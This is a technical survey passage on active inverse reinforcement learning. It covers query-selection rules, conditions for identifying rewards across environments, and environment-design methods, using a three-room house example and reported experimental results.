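Generalized binary search works like a game of twenty questions. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rewards and works out which actions each one makes optimal in each state. Each candidate then votes on every action, with $h_k(s,a) = 1$ if candidate $k$ makes the action optimal and $-1$ if not. The learner weights the votes by the candidates' probabilities $p_k$ and computes

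$$W(s) = \max_a \sum_k p_k\, h_k(s,a)$$

A value near 1 means that nearly all the probability is on candidates that agree about some action. The learner asks the expert about the state with the lowest value, where the candidates disagree most. It then raises the probability of the candidates that fit the answer and lowers that of the others. It doesn't eliminate any, because the expert may have made a mistake.

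If the learner doesn't underestimate the expert's error rate, and the candidates' best actions vary between states in a suitably regular way, the chance of ending up with the wrong candidate after $t$ queries is at most $N(1-\lambda)^t$, where $N$ is the number of candidates and $\lambda$ depends on the expert's noise and on how well the states separate the candidates. The number of queries needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of $N$, so squaring the number of candidates at most doubles it.

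However, the candidates are in effect policies. Two rewards with the same optimal actions in every state produce identical votes, so the method keeps only one of them. For example, it would treat (1, 0.4, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) as a single candidate.

The savings also depend on having a list restricted by assumptions that connect one state to another. If the reward can vary freely with the state and action, every policy is optimal for some reward, and an answer in one state gives the learner no information about any other. In the house there are 27 ways to assign one action to each room, and the learner would have to ask in all three rooms. If the reward depends only on the room, and no two rooms tie, only three of those policies are possible and one answer is enough.

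### When the learner has to travel to ask

These rules assume that the learner knows the dynamics and can ask about any state. AceIRL, the algorithm in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drops both assumptions. The learner moves through an unknown environment, and the expert recommends an action in each state the learner reaches. The learner has to study the environment as well as the expert, because an expert who prefers a treasure to a carrot may still recommend the path to the carrot if the treasure is very hard to reach.

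AceIRL counts how many times, $n$, it has tried action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ of an episode. From this it computes a bound on the error in the reward:

$$C_h(s,a) = (H-h)\,R_{\max} \min\left(1,\, 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n}}\right)$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\ell$ is a logarithmic term. The learner adds up these bounds along the paths it might take, using its current estimate of the dynamics. It then explores in the way it expects to reduce the total most, considering only policies that could still be optimal. It stops when the total from the starting state falls to a quarter of the permitted error.

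The paper compares AceIRL with random exploration in simulations, with 50 runs per environment. Each method had to find a policy that fell short of the best policy by less than 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies. In an environment with four paths, only one of which leads to a reward, AceIRL needed 10,780 samples on average and random exploration needed 17,840. In another, made of two chains of states, the figures were 11,580 and 23,640. In a small gridworld and a set of random environments, AceIRL had no clear advantage. A simpler version that always headed for the greatest current uncertainty did worse than random exploration on the four paths, needing 24,180 samples. A learner that could jump to any state needed only 1,900 there, even though it spread its samples evenly, so most of the samples the other methods needed there went to reaching the right states.

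### Expected information gain

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score each starting state $s$ by its expected information gain about the reward:

$$\text{EIG}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid r, s}\big[\log p(\tau \mid r, s) - \log p(\tau \mid s)\big]$$

Here $r$ is a reward drawn from the learner's current distribution and $\tau$ is a demonstration. To estimate the gain, the learner samples several rewards and simulates demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert under each one. It then compares the probability of each demonstration under the reward that produced it with the average probability under all the sampled rewards. If the two differ a lot, a real demonstration would help distinguish the rewards. In the jail, the simulated expert chooses at random in the same way under every reward, so the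 gain is zero and the learner asks somewhere else.

The later paper by Bajgar and colleagues adds a rule called PAC-EIG for when the main goal is a good policy. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's regret (its shortfall from the best possible return) is at most $\epsilon$. If a policy's regret is $\epsilon$, then in at least one state its action must be worse than the best one by at least $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$. The learner therefore compares its chosen action in each state with every alternative, and each alternative may be no better, better by less than this threshold, or better by at least the threshold. PAC-EIG picks the query expected to give the most information about which of these is true.

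Seeking information about the total regret can go wrong, though it may seem simpler. Suppose a learner can take a safe action worth 0 or choose between two others, one worth 50 and the other −100, without knowing which is which. It takes the safe action and knows that its regret is 50, so it has nothing to learn about the size of the regret. But if it asked the expert, it would probably find out which action is worth 50.

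Bajgar and colleagues prove that, as long as no policy meets the PAC standard, there is a state where a query has an expected information gain of at least

$$\frac{\delta\,(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon})^2}{4A^2(A-1)^3 S}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it must eventually meet the standard. This bound is very loose. For a 10 by 10 grid with five actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it allows about 9 trillion queries. Its main value is to show that PAC-EIG can't get stuck in a place like the jail. The probability in the guarantee is also the learner's own, so it is only as reliable as the learner's initial distribution over rewards and its assumed value of $\beta$.

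### How well the rules work

Bajgar and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of grid, with 16 random versions of each and 150 queries per run. The expert was simulated, and each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one.

| Grid | Expert's $\beta$ | Answer to each query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6, with a jail and three types of obstacle of unknown cost | 4 | A whole demonstration | Both information-gain rules found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 versions |
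| 10 by 10, with a random reward on each square and two possible starting squares | 4 | One action | A weighted form of PAC-EIG reached zero regret, and met the PAC standard with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, by query 50 |
| 8 by 8, with a random reward on each square and any starting square | 2 | One action, or up to five steps | With single actions, both information-gain rules beat random choice and all but one of the older rules |

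The weighting in the 10 by 10 grid gives more importance to squares the learner's policy visits often. Without it, PAC-EIG did about as well as the rule based on information about the reward.

Bajgar and colleagues plot the results of random choice next to those of their rules, but they don't report how many demonstrations the rules save. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain why no single number would apply everywhere. If only a fixed number of squares in an $n$ by $n$ grid are informative, random choice needs on the order of $n^2$ queries to find them, while a rule that targets them needs no more queries as the grid grows. With one informative square, random choice takes 100 queries on average to find it in a 10 by 10 grid and 10,000 in a 100 by 100 grid. If most squares are informative, targeting them saves far fewer queries.

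The older rule that did comparably well on the 8 by 8 grid comes from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Under this rule, the learner asks what the expert would do in the state from which its current policy risks the greatest loss, and it can stop asking once that risk is low enough. Bajgar and colleagues consider the rule a strong option, but they point out that the risk in one state may come from a decision made later. Suppose a choice between +2 and −2 always leads to a choice between +10 and −10, and the learner doesn't know which action is which in either state. The risk is greatest at the first choice because it includes the risk from the second. With a discount of 0.9 and both starting states equally likely, asking at the first choice reduces the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking at the second reduces it to 1.

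### Actions, demonstrations and critiques

A whole demonstration takes more effort than a single answer but covers more states. In their first paper, Bajgar and colleagues found that the learner learned more from one demonstration than from one action. However, it learned even more from about as many single actions as the demonstration had steps, because it could pick the state for each one. Which is better depends on what is easier for the expert. A driver may find it easier to drive for a while in a simulator than to label a series of unrelated snapshots.

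In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum have the learner propose a path and the expert mark which stretches are good and which are bad. This also works for an expert who isn't present to give a demonstration or doesn't know what actions a robot can take. The learner draws rewards from its current distribution and computes an optimal path for each, so that the paths make sense to a person. It then proposes the path whose labels it expects to be most informative. A "good" label means that an action is optimal, and a "bad" label means that it isn't.

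In 8 by 8 grids, the expert needed about two dividing marks on average to label all eight steps of a path. Cui and Niekum compared this with the method of Lopes and colleagues, which asked the expert to name eight separate actions in each round. In grids with 48 features, that method learned faster per round at first, since naming the best action usually gives the learner more information than calling another one bad. Critiques nearly caught up after 12 rounds and did better per unit of effort. Cui and Niekum counted a dividing mark and a named action as equal effort and used a simulated expert, so their comparison doesn't show how hard people would find either task.

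Critiques have the same limit as the other state queries. In the house, an optimal expert would label both the move from A to B and the move from A to C as bad, without showing which is worse.

### Why aim for a good policy

Potential shaping explains why Bajgar and colleagues can guarantee a good policy but not the exact reward. Regret depends only on the differences between Q-values in each state. Shaping does not change these differences, and a Boltzmann-rational expert's answers eventually reveal them. If the reward can depend on the action, those answers do not determine the potential, and the learner can choose between potentials only by its initial assumptions.

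A learner that tries to identify the exact reward can also waste queries on squares the policy already avoids. This mattered on the 10 by 10 grid, where the policy had to work from only two starting squares. On the 8 by 8 grid, where it had to work from every square, choosing queries for information about the reward gave similar results to choosing them for information about regret.

A policy that is good only while A is open doesn't settle whether the expert prefers B to C. To learn that from a single answer by an optimal expert, the learner would have to lock A before asking. It would then be choosing the dynamics, as in the work of Villin and colleagues, and not just the state.

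## Changing the environment in which the expert acts

The rewards (1, 0.4, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) fit the same behaviour while room A is open, but locking A with the expert outside separates them. The expert's reward is unchanged, but the expert now has to choose between the other two rooms, which the learner couldn't rank before.

Amin and Singh describe the gain as an intersection. Each environment $E$, together with the policy $\pi$ that the expert follows there, leaves a feasible set $K(E,\pi)$. A reward survives a series of experiments $\mathcal{E}$ only if it belongs to every one of these sets:

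$$K(\mathcal{E}) = \bigcap_{(E,\pi) \in \mathcal{E}} K(E,\pi)$$

The expert's behavior in the open house is consistent with a third of all combinations of rewards between 0 and 1. The expert's choice of B in the locked house adds the constraint $R(B) \ge R(C)$, which reduces that fraction to a sixth.

A new environment doesn't always help. If someone locks B instead, the expert still goes to A, which only confirms that A is at least as good as C. Even with A locked, the learner finds out the order of the rooms but not how much better one is than another. The rewards (1, 0.9, 0) still fit everything the expert has done. To learn the size of the differences, the learner needs either an expert whose mistakes reveal it or a more carefully designed environment.

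### Two environments and a noisy expert

Even with a maximum-entropy expert, one environment leaves potential shaping undetermined if the reward can depend on the action, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave a formula for all the rewards that fit such an expert's policy:

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

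The learner can calculate the first term from the frequencies of the expert's choices, given the entropy weight $\alpha$. The values $V$ can be anything, so the nine rewards for room-action pairs in the house depend on three unknown numbers.

The locked house gives a second formula for the same nine rewards, with three unknown values of its own. Setting the two formulas equal produces nine equations in six unknowns. These equations can never determine the rewards completely, because adding a constant to every reward changes the values in both houses without changing any behaviour. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if the equations leave only this constant undetermined. They proved that two such environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

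Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that is easy to check by computer. Let $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ hold the transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_A} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_A} \end{pmatrix} = 2S-1$$

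where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The rank counts how many of the equations are independent, and $2S-1$ is the most it can be.

For three rooms, the rank must be 5 to identify the reward. Suppose that an expert who tries a locked door stays in the same room. Comparing the open house with one where both doors into A are locked gives a rank of 5. If only the door between B and A is locked, the rank is 4, and the learner can't rule out a potential on C because the lock doesn't affect entering or leaving C.

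An expert's behavior in the second house can distinguish the true rewards from the shaped rewards in the earlier table, which use a potential of 5 on B. With A locked, an expert in B ends up in B whether they try the door to A or stay put. Under the true rewards, both actions earn 0.4, so the expert chooses them equally often. Under the shaped rewards, trying the door earns $-4.6$ and staying earns $-0.1$, so an expert with $\alpha = 0.2$ would stay about six billion times as often as they would try the door.

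This comparison assumes that the expert's reward for trying the door is the same whether or not it opens. If the reward can also depend on the outcome, the learner could not have found the reward for a failed attempt by watching the expert in the open house, where no attempt fails.

The learner in these results is passive, so existing recordings from both houses would be enough for it. Rolland and colleagues note that they could even come from one expert whose surroundings change over time, as they do in financial markets. The environments don't have to be specially designed either. In 100 trials with randomly generated dynamics, 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, the maximum. Two grids that differed only in how often a move took the expert somewhere unintended also met the condition.

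### Differences in patience, and things the expert can't affect

Changing the discount can also distinguish the two experts without changing the house. The shaping terms cancel only at the discount they were designed for. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the penalty of 5 for leaving B one step after entering counts for only 2.5, which is less than the 4.5 gained on entry. An optimal expert with the shaped rewards would then move to B and stay there, while one with the true rewards would still go to A.

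Rolland and colleagues found that two known discounts are enough exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} P_{a_1}-P_{a_2} \\ \vdots \\ P_{a_1}-P_{a_A} \end{pmatrix} = S-1$$

The open house passes this test, with a rank of 2. The same condition determines whether a single maximum-entropy expert is enough when the reward depends only on the state. In the open house, a learner who already knows that the reward depends only on the room therefore does not need a second environment or discount.

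No amount of variety in the environment helps identify how the reward depends on parts of the state that the expert can't influence. Suppose the state includes the weather, and the expert enjoys sunny days. They can't change the weather, so they act as they would if they didn't care about it. Rolland and colleagues proved that such a variable prevents identification of the reward, however many experts are observed, even if the variable's own dynamics differ between environments. In their model of a firm exposed to random productivity shocks, the rank was 552, but identification required a rank of 799.

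However, a learner may not need to know how much the expert likes the sun. Rolland and colleagues also proved that any reward that fits two experts gives optimal behaviour in a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this in a grid with wind. After the learner had observed four experts in different wind conditions, further experts gave it no new information. The learned reward still differed from the true one, but it produced the right policy under new wind conditions. The firm's reward also became identifiable once the learner knew that it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment.

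### Environments that are nearly the same

The rank condition is either met or not, and it assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, two environments can satisfy the condition and still be nearly useless together for estimating the reward. Cao and colleagues noted that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the estimated reward when the equations are nearly redundant.

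*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, one good and one bad. The expert receives a reward of 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad one. In the first environment, actions don't affect the next state. In the second, their only effect is that one action in the bad state slightly raises the chance of staying there. This small effect is enough to satisfy the rank condition.

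Suppose that action raises the chance by one percentage point. With the example's discount of 0.9 and entropy weight of 1, the expert chooses it about 49.8% of the time, while an expert with the opposite reward, who prefers the bad state, would choose it about 50.2% of the time. The learner would need to see more than 70,000 choices in the bad state before the evidence favoured the true reward by 20 to 1. A learner that settles on the opposite reward does worse than the expert in a third environment, where the expert can choose whether to leave the good state. The expert leaves about 34% of the time, and the learner about 64%.

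If possible rewards are drawn as points on a sheet of paper, each environment confines the reward to a line, and the true reward lies where the lines cross. With limited data, each line becomes a strip. Strips that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small patch, but almost parallel strips have a long, thin overlap, so the learner's estimate can be inside both strips and still be far from the true reward.

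With more states, the lines become subspaces, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the angles between them, called principal angles. The smallest angle is always zero, because no environment can detect a constant added to every reward. The second-smallest, $\theta_2$, is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. If both experts fall short of the best possible return under the learned reward by at most $\hat\varepsilon$, then a policy trained on that reward in any other environment falls short under the true reward by at most

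$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the expert's entropy bonus and the size of the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

A reward learned from one expert can still work in a similar environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the possible loss is small if the largest angle between the old and new environments is small. So a driving reward learned in one city might work in another with similar roads, even though demonstrations from one city can't determine the whole reward.

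These guarantees are very conservative. With the usual entropy bonus, one factor in the bound for two experts is $A^{2+1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is about 240 million for five actions and a discount of 0.9. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and present the result as a worst case. In experiments that support the general pattern, they simulated one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, and varied the wind's strength from almost nothing to a push at every step. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward became more accurate and transferred better to a south wind.

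### Setting the dynamics at will

Amin and Singh showed that a learner can measure the size of an optimal expert's preferences by building the right environments, even though the expert makes no mistakes that would reveal it. In their setting, the reward depends only on the state. The learner can set any dynamics on a given set of states, and it sees the expert's whole policy in each environment.

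The learner begins by finding the best and worst states. It divides the states into pairs and gives the expert two actions in each state, one to stay and one to move to the other state in the pair. The expert's choice shows which state is at least as good as the other. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The learner finds the worst state in the same way.

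It then turns the best and worst states into places the expert can never leave. In every other state $s$, the expert can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $p$ and the best state otherwise. Staying is at least as good as gambling exactly when

$$R(s) \ge p\,R_{\min} + (1-p)\,R_{\max}$$

The discount doesn't appear because both options lead to a constant expected reward at every later step. If the expert gambles, the learner raises $p$ to make the next gamble less attractive, and if the expert stays, the learner lowers $p$. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards for that state, and one environment can test all the states together, each with its own $p$.

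With $d$ states, the learner can find every reward to within $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, using

$$O\!\left(\log \frac{d}{\epsilon}\right)$$

environments. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, 27 are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven for the gambles. This count makes the task look easier than it is for the expert, who has to decide what to do in up to 1,000 states in each environment. The learner uses about 9,000 of those choices in all.

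In the three-room house, the expert's behaviour has already shown that A is the best room and C the worst, but not where B lies between them. To find out, the learner offers the expert a choice between staying in B permanently and taking a gamble that leads permanently to C with probability $p$ and to A otherwise.

| Probability of C | Average reward per step from the gamble | Expert's choice | Remaining range for B |
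|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | Stay | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.5625 | 0.4375 | Gamble | 0.375 to 0.4375 |

After four answers, the learner knows B's reward, which is really 0.4, to within a range 1/16 wide. A learner that had to choose all its gambles in advance would need 15, one at every multiple of 1/16 between 0 and 1, to guarantee the same precision. To narrow the range to 1/1,024, an adaptive learner needs ten gambles and a learner with a fixed list needs 1,023.

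A passive learner with recordings of those 15 gambles would reach the same range as the adaptive learner. Adaptivity therefore makes learning faster, but B's reward is identifiable because the gambles vary. Without the gambles, neither learner could distinguish 0.4 from 0.9, however many times it watched the expert in the open and locked houses.

Binary search can fail if the expert makes mistakes, because one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward. Its later tests also use gambles that the expert finds almost as good as staying, and these are the choices a noisy expert is most likely to get wrong. A Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 5$ would choose the better option only 54% of the time in the last test, and would get all four tests right about one time in four. The learner would have to repeat each test, or estimate the reward from the frequencies of the expert's choices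 instead of treating each choice as certain evidence.

### Varying a known bonus

Amin and colleagues found a version of the search that keeps the environment's dynamics the same in every task. Their learner adds a known amount, positive or negative, to the expert's own reward in each state, and the expert maximises the total. One state, the reference, has its reward set to 0, and the expert can't leave it. In every other state, the expert can stay or move to the reference state.

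Suppose C is the reference room. If the expert stays in B despite a charge of 0.25 per step, B must be worth at least 0.25 more than C. If they leave when the charge is 0.5, B must be worth at most 0.5 more. The learner can search for the charge at which the expert is indifferent, which equals the difference in value between the two rooms. If the learner knows only that this difference lies between −1 and 1, charges of 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375 narrow the range to between 0.375 and 0.4375. The learner can vary the charge for A at the same time, and the same five tasks show that A is worth between 0.9375 and 1 more than C.

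The number of tasks is $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$, however many states there are. The learner compares each state with the same reference, so it doesn't need to find the best and worst states first. It still has to see what the expert does in every state.

A known bonus also fixes the unit of reward, which gambles can't do. Experts with rewards (1, 0.4, 0) and (2, 0.8, 0) accept the same gambles, but under a penalty of 0.6 for staying in B, the first leaves for C and the second stays. For a maximum-entropy expert, the known weight on entropy also fixes the unit, so Cao and colleagues can identify the reward up to an additive constant.

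This unit is reliable only to the extent that the expert values the bonus as much as the learner assumes. If the bonus is money and the expert cares half as much about money as the learner assumes, every difference between rooms will appear twice as large as it is, though the ratios between these differences will still be correct.

### How realistic is this much control?

Few learners can set the dynamics at will. An experimenter can move the walls of a mouse's maze but can't give the mouse an action that takes it directly to the opposite corner. Amin and Singh call it "unrealistic" to assume that a learner can change the expert's environment arbitrarily. The expert also has to understand each new environment. Someone who doesn't know that A is locked may keep trying the door, and the learner could mistake this for a preference. Changing the environment may also alter a person's reward, since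 a room may be less pleasant when they can never leave it.

The objection shows that the algorithm is impractical, but its identifiability result still holds. When the reward depends only on the state, an optimal expert's behaviour across enough environments can determine it up to scale and a constant. Any larger ambiguity comes from watching the expert in too few environments. The results for maximum-entropy experts need two environments that differ enough, but the learner doesn't have to control them. In the three-room house, observing the expert with A unlocked and then locked is sufficient.

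Many learners also have some control over the environment, though far too little to set every transition. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics laboratory, which can easily change the starting position, mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. A driving simulator can similarly vary the road conditions. These adjustments let learners choose the environment in which they next observe the expert, although they don't allow arbitrary gambles between states.

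## Learning with limited control over the tasks

A robotics laboratory may have ten versions of a task ready to run and can choose which one the expert demonstrates next. A household assistant has less control because it has to do whatever job comes up. It learns about its owner's reward mainly when the owner corrects it.

### Ruling out as many rewards as possible

A learner that tries every environment on a fixed menu gets all the information the menu can provide. The expert rarely has time for that, so the learner needs a way to get most of the information from a few environments. Amin and Singh measure what is left to learn by the volume of the feasible set $K$. For each environment $E$, their learner works out which policies the expert might show there and how much volume each would remove. It assumes the least helpful answer and picks the environment with the largest guaranteed cut:

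$$\arg\max_{E}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[\operatorname{Vol}(K) - \operatorname{Vol}(K \cap K(E,\pi))\big]$$

Suppose the learner has already watched the expert in the open three-room house and can now choose from a menu of three more houses, each with a different room locked. Locking A halves the feasible set whichever room the expert then chooses, while locking B or C leaves the set unchanged. Under the rule, the learner therefore picks the house with A locked.

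The rule is greedy, meaning it looks only one step ahead. It still does well because returns diminish, since an environment never removes more volume late in the sequence than it would have removed earlier. Amin and Singh use this to prove that if the best possible strategy guarantees removing a certain volume with $n$ environments, the greedy rule comes within $\epsilon$ of that volume with $n \ln(V/\epsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the initial volume. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 1% of $V$, 24 greedy choices are enough to come that close to what the best strategy guarantees with five.

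But volume is a poor measure of progress when there are many states. With 100 states, the feasible set could shrink to 1% of its original volume while each state's reward keeps 95.5% of its original range, because $0.955^{100}$ is about 0.01. The guarantee could then hold even though the learner knows almost nothing about the reward in any particular state.

The experiment with 10 by 10 mazes is better evidence. The learner could change the dynamics only by building walls, and again one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. In each round, the greedy learner drew ten random mazes, used sampled rewards to estimate how much volume each would remove, and watched the expert in the one with the highest estimate. Two other learners used a random maze every round.

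After 25 rounds, the greedy learner's largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of the two random learners. The greedy learner had reached 0.97 by round 16. The best result with a single maze was an error of more than 5, so most of the improvement came from variety in the mazes, which the random learners also had. But a learner that found the square worth 10 and missed the other five rewards entirely would have an error of 1, barely more than the random learner's 0.97. Only the greedy learner's error was small enough to pick out the minor rewards reliably.

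### Looking for the environment where the learner would do worst

Some of the volume that the greedy rule removes may have no effect on how well the learner acts. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule that counts only expected losses. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards. For each environment, it finds the policy with the smallest expected loss, and it then asks for a demonstration in the environment where even that policy is expected to lose the most:

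$$\max_{E}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,E} - V^{\pi}_{R,E}\big]$$

Suppose all the feasible rewards in the house are equally likely. When A is open, the learner goes there and loses nothing. When A is locked, B and C look equally good, and the learner expects to lose about 1.1 by picking either one. It therefore chooses the same house as the greedy rule. If the largest expected loss on the menu falls to zero, the average of the remaining rewards gives an optimal policy in every environment on the menu, and the learner can stop.

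Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the rule in mazes with three goals and several strips of lava. The learner could move obstacles and saw two demonstrations per maze. After three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that stayed in the first maze found only the nearest goal, since the expert never had a reason to visit the others. In another version of the task, a learner given random mazes hadn't found all three goals after eight mazes.

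The results were less clear in continuous tasks, where the learner can't compute its distribution over rewards exactly. Instead, it fits a separate reward to each environment it has seen, then looks for an environment where its overall estimate does badly according to those rewards. Each method used 50 demonstrations. The table shows scores in environments where the learner had never seen the expert, with 100 matching the expert and 0 matching random behaviour.

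| Task | One environment | Several chosen at random | Several chosen by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Simulated hopping robot | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| Simulated running robot | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Simulated swimming robot | 44 | 53 | 69 |

The rule clearly helped in the maze and with the swimming robot. For the other two robots, random choice did slightly better, but the differences are within the margin of error. Those robots benefited from seeing several environments, regardless of how the environments were chosen. Simply copying the expert scored 130 with the swimming robot, so changes to its body and to gravity apparently didn't require a different policy, and the task is a weak test of transfer.

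### Measuring information by curvature

Villin and colleagues measure how informative an environment is by how strongly the expert's behaviour there depends on the reward. They assume a maximum-entropy expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\theta$. Let $V^*_E(\theta)$ be the best value the expert can achieve in environment $E$, including the entropy bonus. The information that $E$ provides is the curvature of this value, meaning its matrix of second derivatives:

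$$\mathcal{H}_E(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V^*_E(\theta)$$

If the curvature is high in some direction, a small change to the weights in that direction noticeably changes what the expert does. If the curvature is zero, the change doesn't affect behaviour, so no number of demonstrations in $E$ will reveal it. This is the case for potential shaping and for changes to the reward in unreachable states.

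Suppose the expert chooses one of two rooms, spends one step there and then stops. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the better room, the curvature for the gap between the two rewards is $\eta p(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is 1 divided by the entropy weight. With $\eta = 5$, the expert chooses B over C 88% of the time, which gives a curvature of 0.52, and A over C more than 99% of the time, which gives 0.03. A choice between B and C therefore gives the learner about 16 times as much information about their reward gap as a choice between A and C gives about theirs. Close decisions are more informative because the same change in rewards has a larger effect on the expert's choices.

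The learner adds up the curvature matrices from the environments it has used so far, giving $\mathcal{H}_k$ after $k$ rounds. It then calculates the information gain of each environment on the menu:

$$g_k(E) = \big\|\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\,\mathcal{H}_E\,\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\big\|$$

With a single unknown weight, $g_k(E)$ is the information $E$ would provide divided by the information the learner already has. With several weights, it is the largest such ratio in any direction. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the learned reward in $E$ is at most $g_k(E)$ times a factor that is the same for every environment. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment that would add the most information relative to what the learner already has, so the learner requests its next demonstration there.

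The curvature depends on $\theta$, which the learner is still trying to find, so the learner starts with a warm-up. It takes the environments in turn until its estimate is good enough to calculate the gains. How long this takes depends on the expert's true reward, so Villin and colleagues set aside a third of the demonstrations for it. The warm-up slightly hurt performance in their experiments. On one kind of menu, the loss was about 15% higher than when the learner chose actively from the start.

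After the warm-up, the loss in any environment on the menu is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{N}$$

where $N$ is the total number of demonstrations, and constants and logarithms are left out. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions of the reward that the menu can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related quantity that also accounts for chance events in the demonstrations. For a learner that takes turns, the same analysis puts the number of environments in place of $d_U$. If a menu has 100 environments but reveals only ten directions, active choice improves the bound tenfold.

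In an environment that isn't on the menu, the loss can include an extra term, proportional to that environment's curvature in directions that nothing on the menu reveals. Only a menu that reveals those directions can remove this bias. For example, if C is locked in every house on the menu, no demonstration shows what C is worth, and the learner may act badly in a house where C is open.

### When choosing beats taking turns

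Suppose a menu has ten houses. Nine differ only in the colour of their walls, and the tenth has A locked. A learner that takes turns among the houses uses nine tenths of its demonstrations to learn the same thing. If all ten houses taught equally different lessons, no rule for choosing among them would do much better than taking turns.

Villin and colleagues tested this with menus of ten randomly generated environments. They measured the difference between two environments by the second-smallest principal angle, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do. In an even menu, every pair differs by about the same amount, while in an uneven one, some environments have much in common with the rest and others have little. The table shows the worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations.

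| How the learner chooses | Even menu | Uneven menu |
|---|---|---|
| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Taking turns | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Information gain after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Information gain from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |

On the even menus, choosing environments by information gain reduced the loss by about a tenth compared with taking turns, though the learner still used the environments almost equally. On the uneven menus, it reduced the loss by about a third, and the learner concentrated on the most isolated environment and on environments where what it learned applied to most of the others.

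The even menus also had much less variety than the uneven ones, with an average angle of 0.03 radians compared with 0.57, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unevenness. The theory doesn't fully explain the result either. The reward had 100 unknown weights, so the menus probably revealed more than ten directions, and with more than ten, the bound for active choice is no better than the bound for taking turns.

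The rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues did slightly worse than taking turns on the even menus and better on the uneven ones. It also needs far more computation, because in each round the learner must compute new optimal policies in every candidate environment under every reward it has estimated so far. With the simulated robots, five rounds took between half a day and a full day on one machine. The information-gain rule instead reuses policies the learner already computed while estimating the reward.

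Active choice helped most on the menus of 100 random mazes, where a learner that chose its mazes did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that went through them in turn did with 100. With 100 demonstrations, the learner that goes in turn sees each maze exactly once, however uninformative it is. Active choice also did better than going in turn on menus of five and 20 mazes.

Choosing all the mazes in advance did worse than taking them in turn, even though it had been competitive on the uneven menus. A learner that plans in advance has to calculate the curvature for an expert with no preferences, who wanders at random, and this is presumably a poor guide to an expert who heads straight for a goal. The advantage in the mazes therefore depended on choosing adaptively, not just on having a rule for choosing.

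### What an unsolvable maze can show

About a third of those mazes had no route to any goal, and the active learner often chose these unsolvable mazes. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that randomly placed walls can create such mazes and that they "yield no information at all".

Villin and colleagues explain that a maximum-entropy expert wanders uniformly in a maze with plenty of space but no reachable goal. If one ordinary square were worth more than the others, the expert would spend more time there, so uniform wandering shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same. This determines most of the reward function. In a solvable maze, the expert goes to a goal and reveals much less about the squares off its route.

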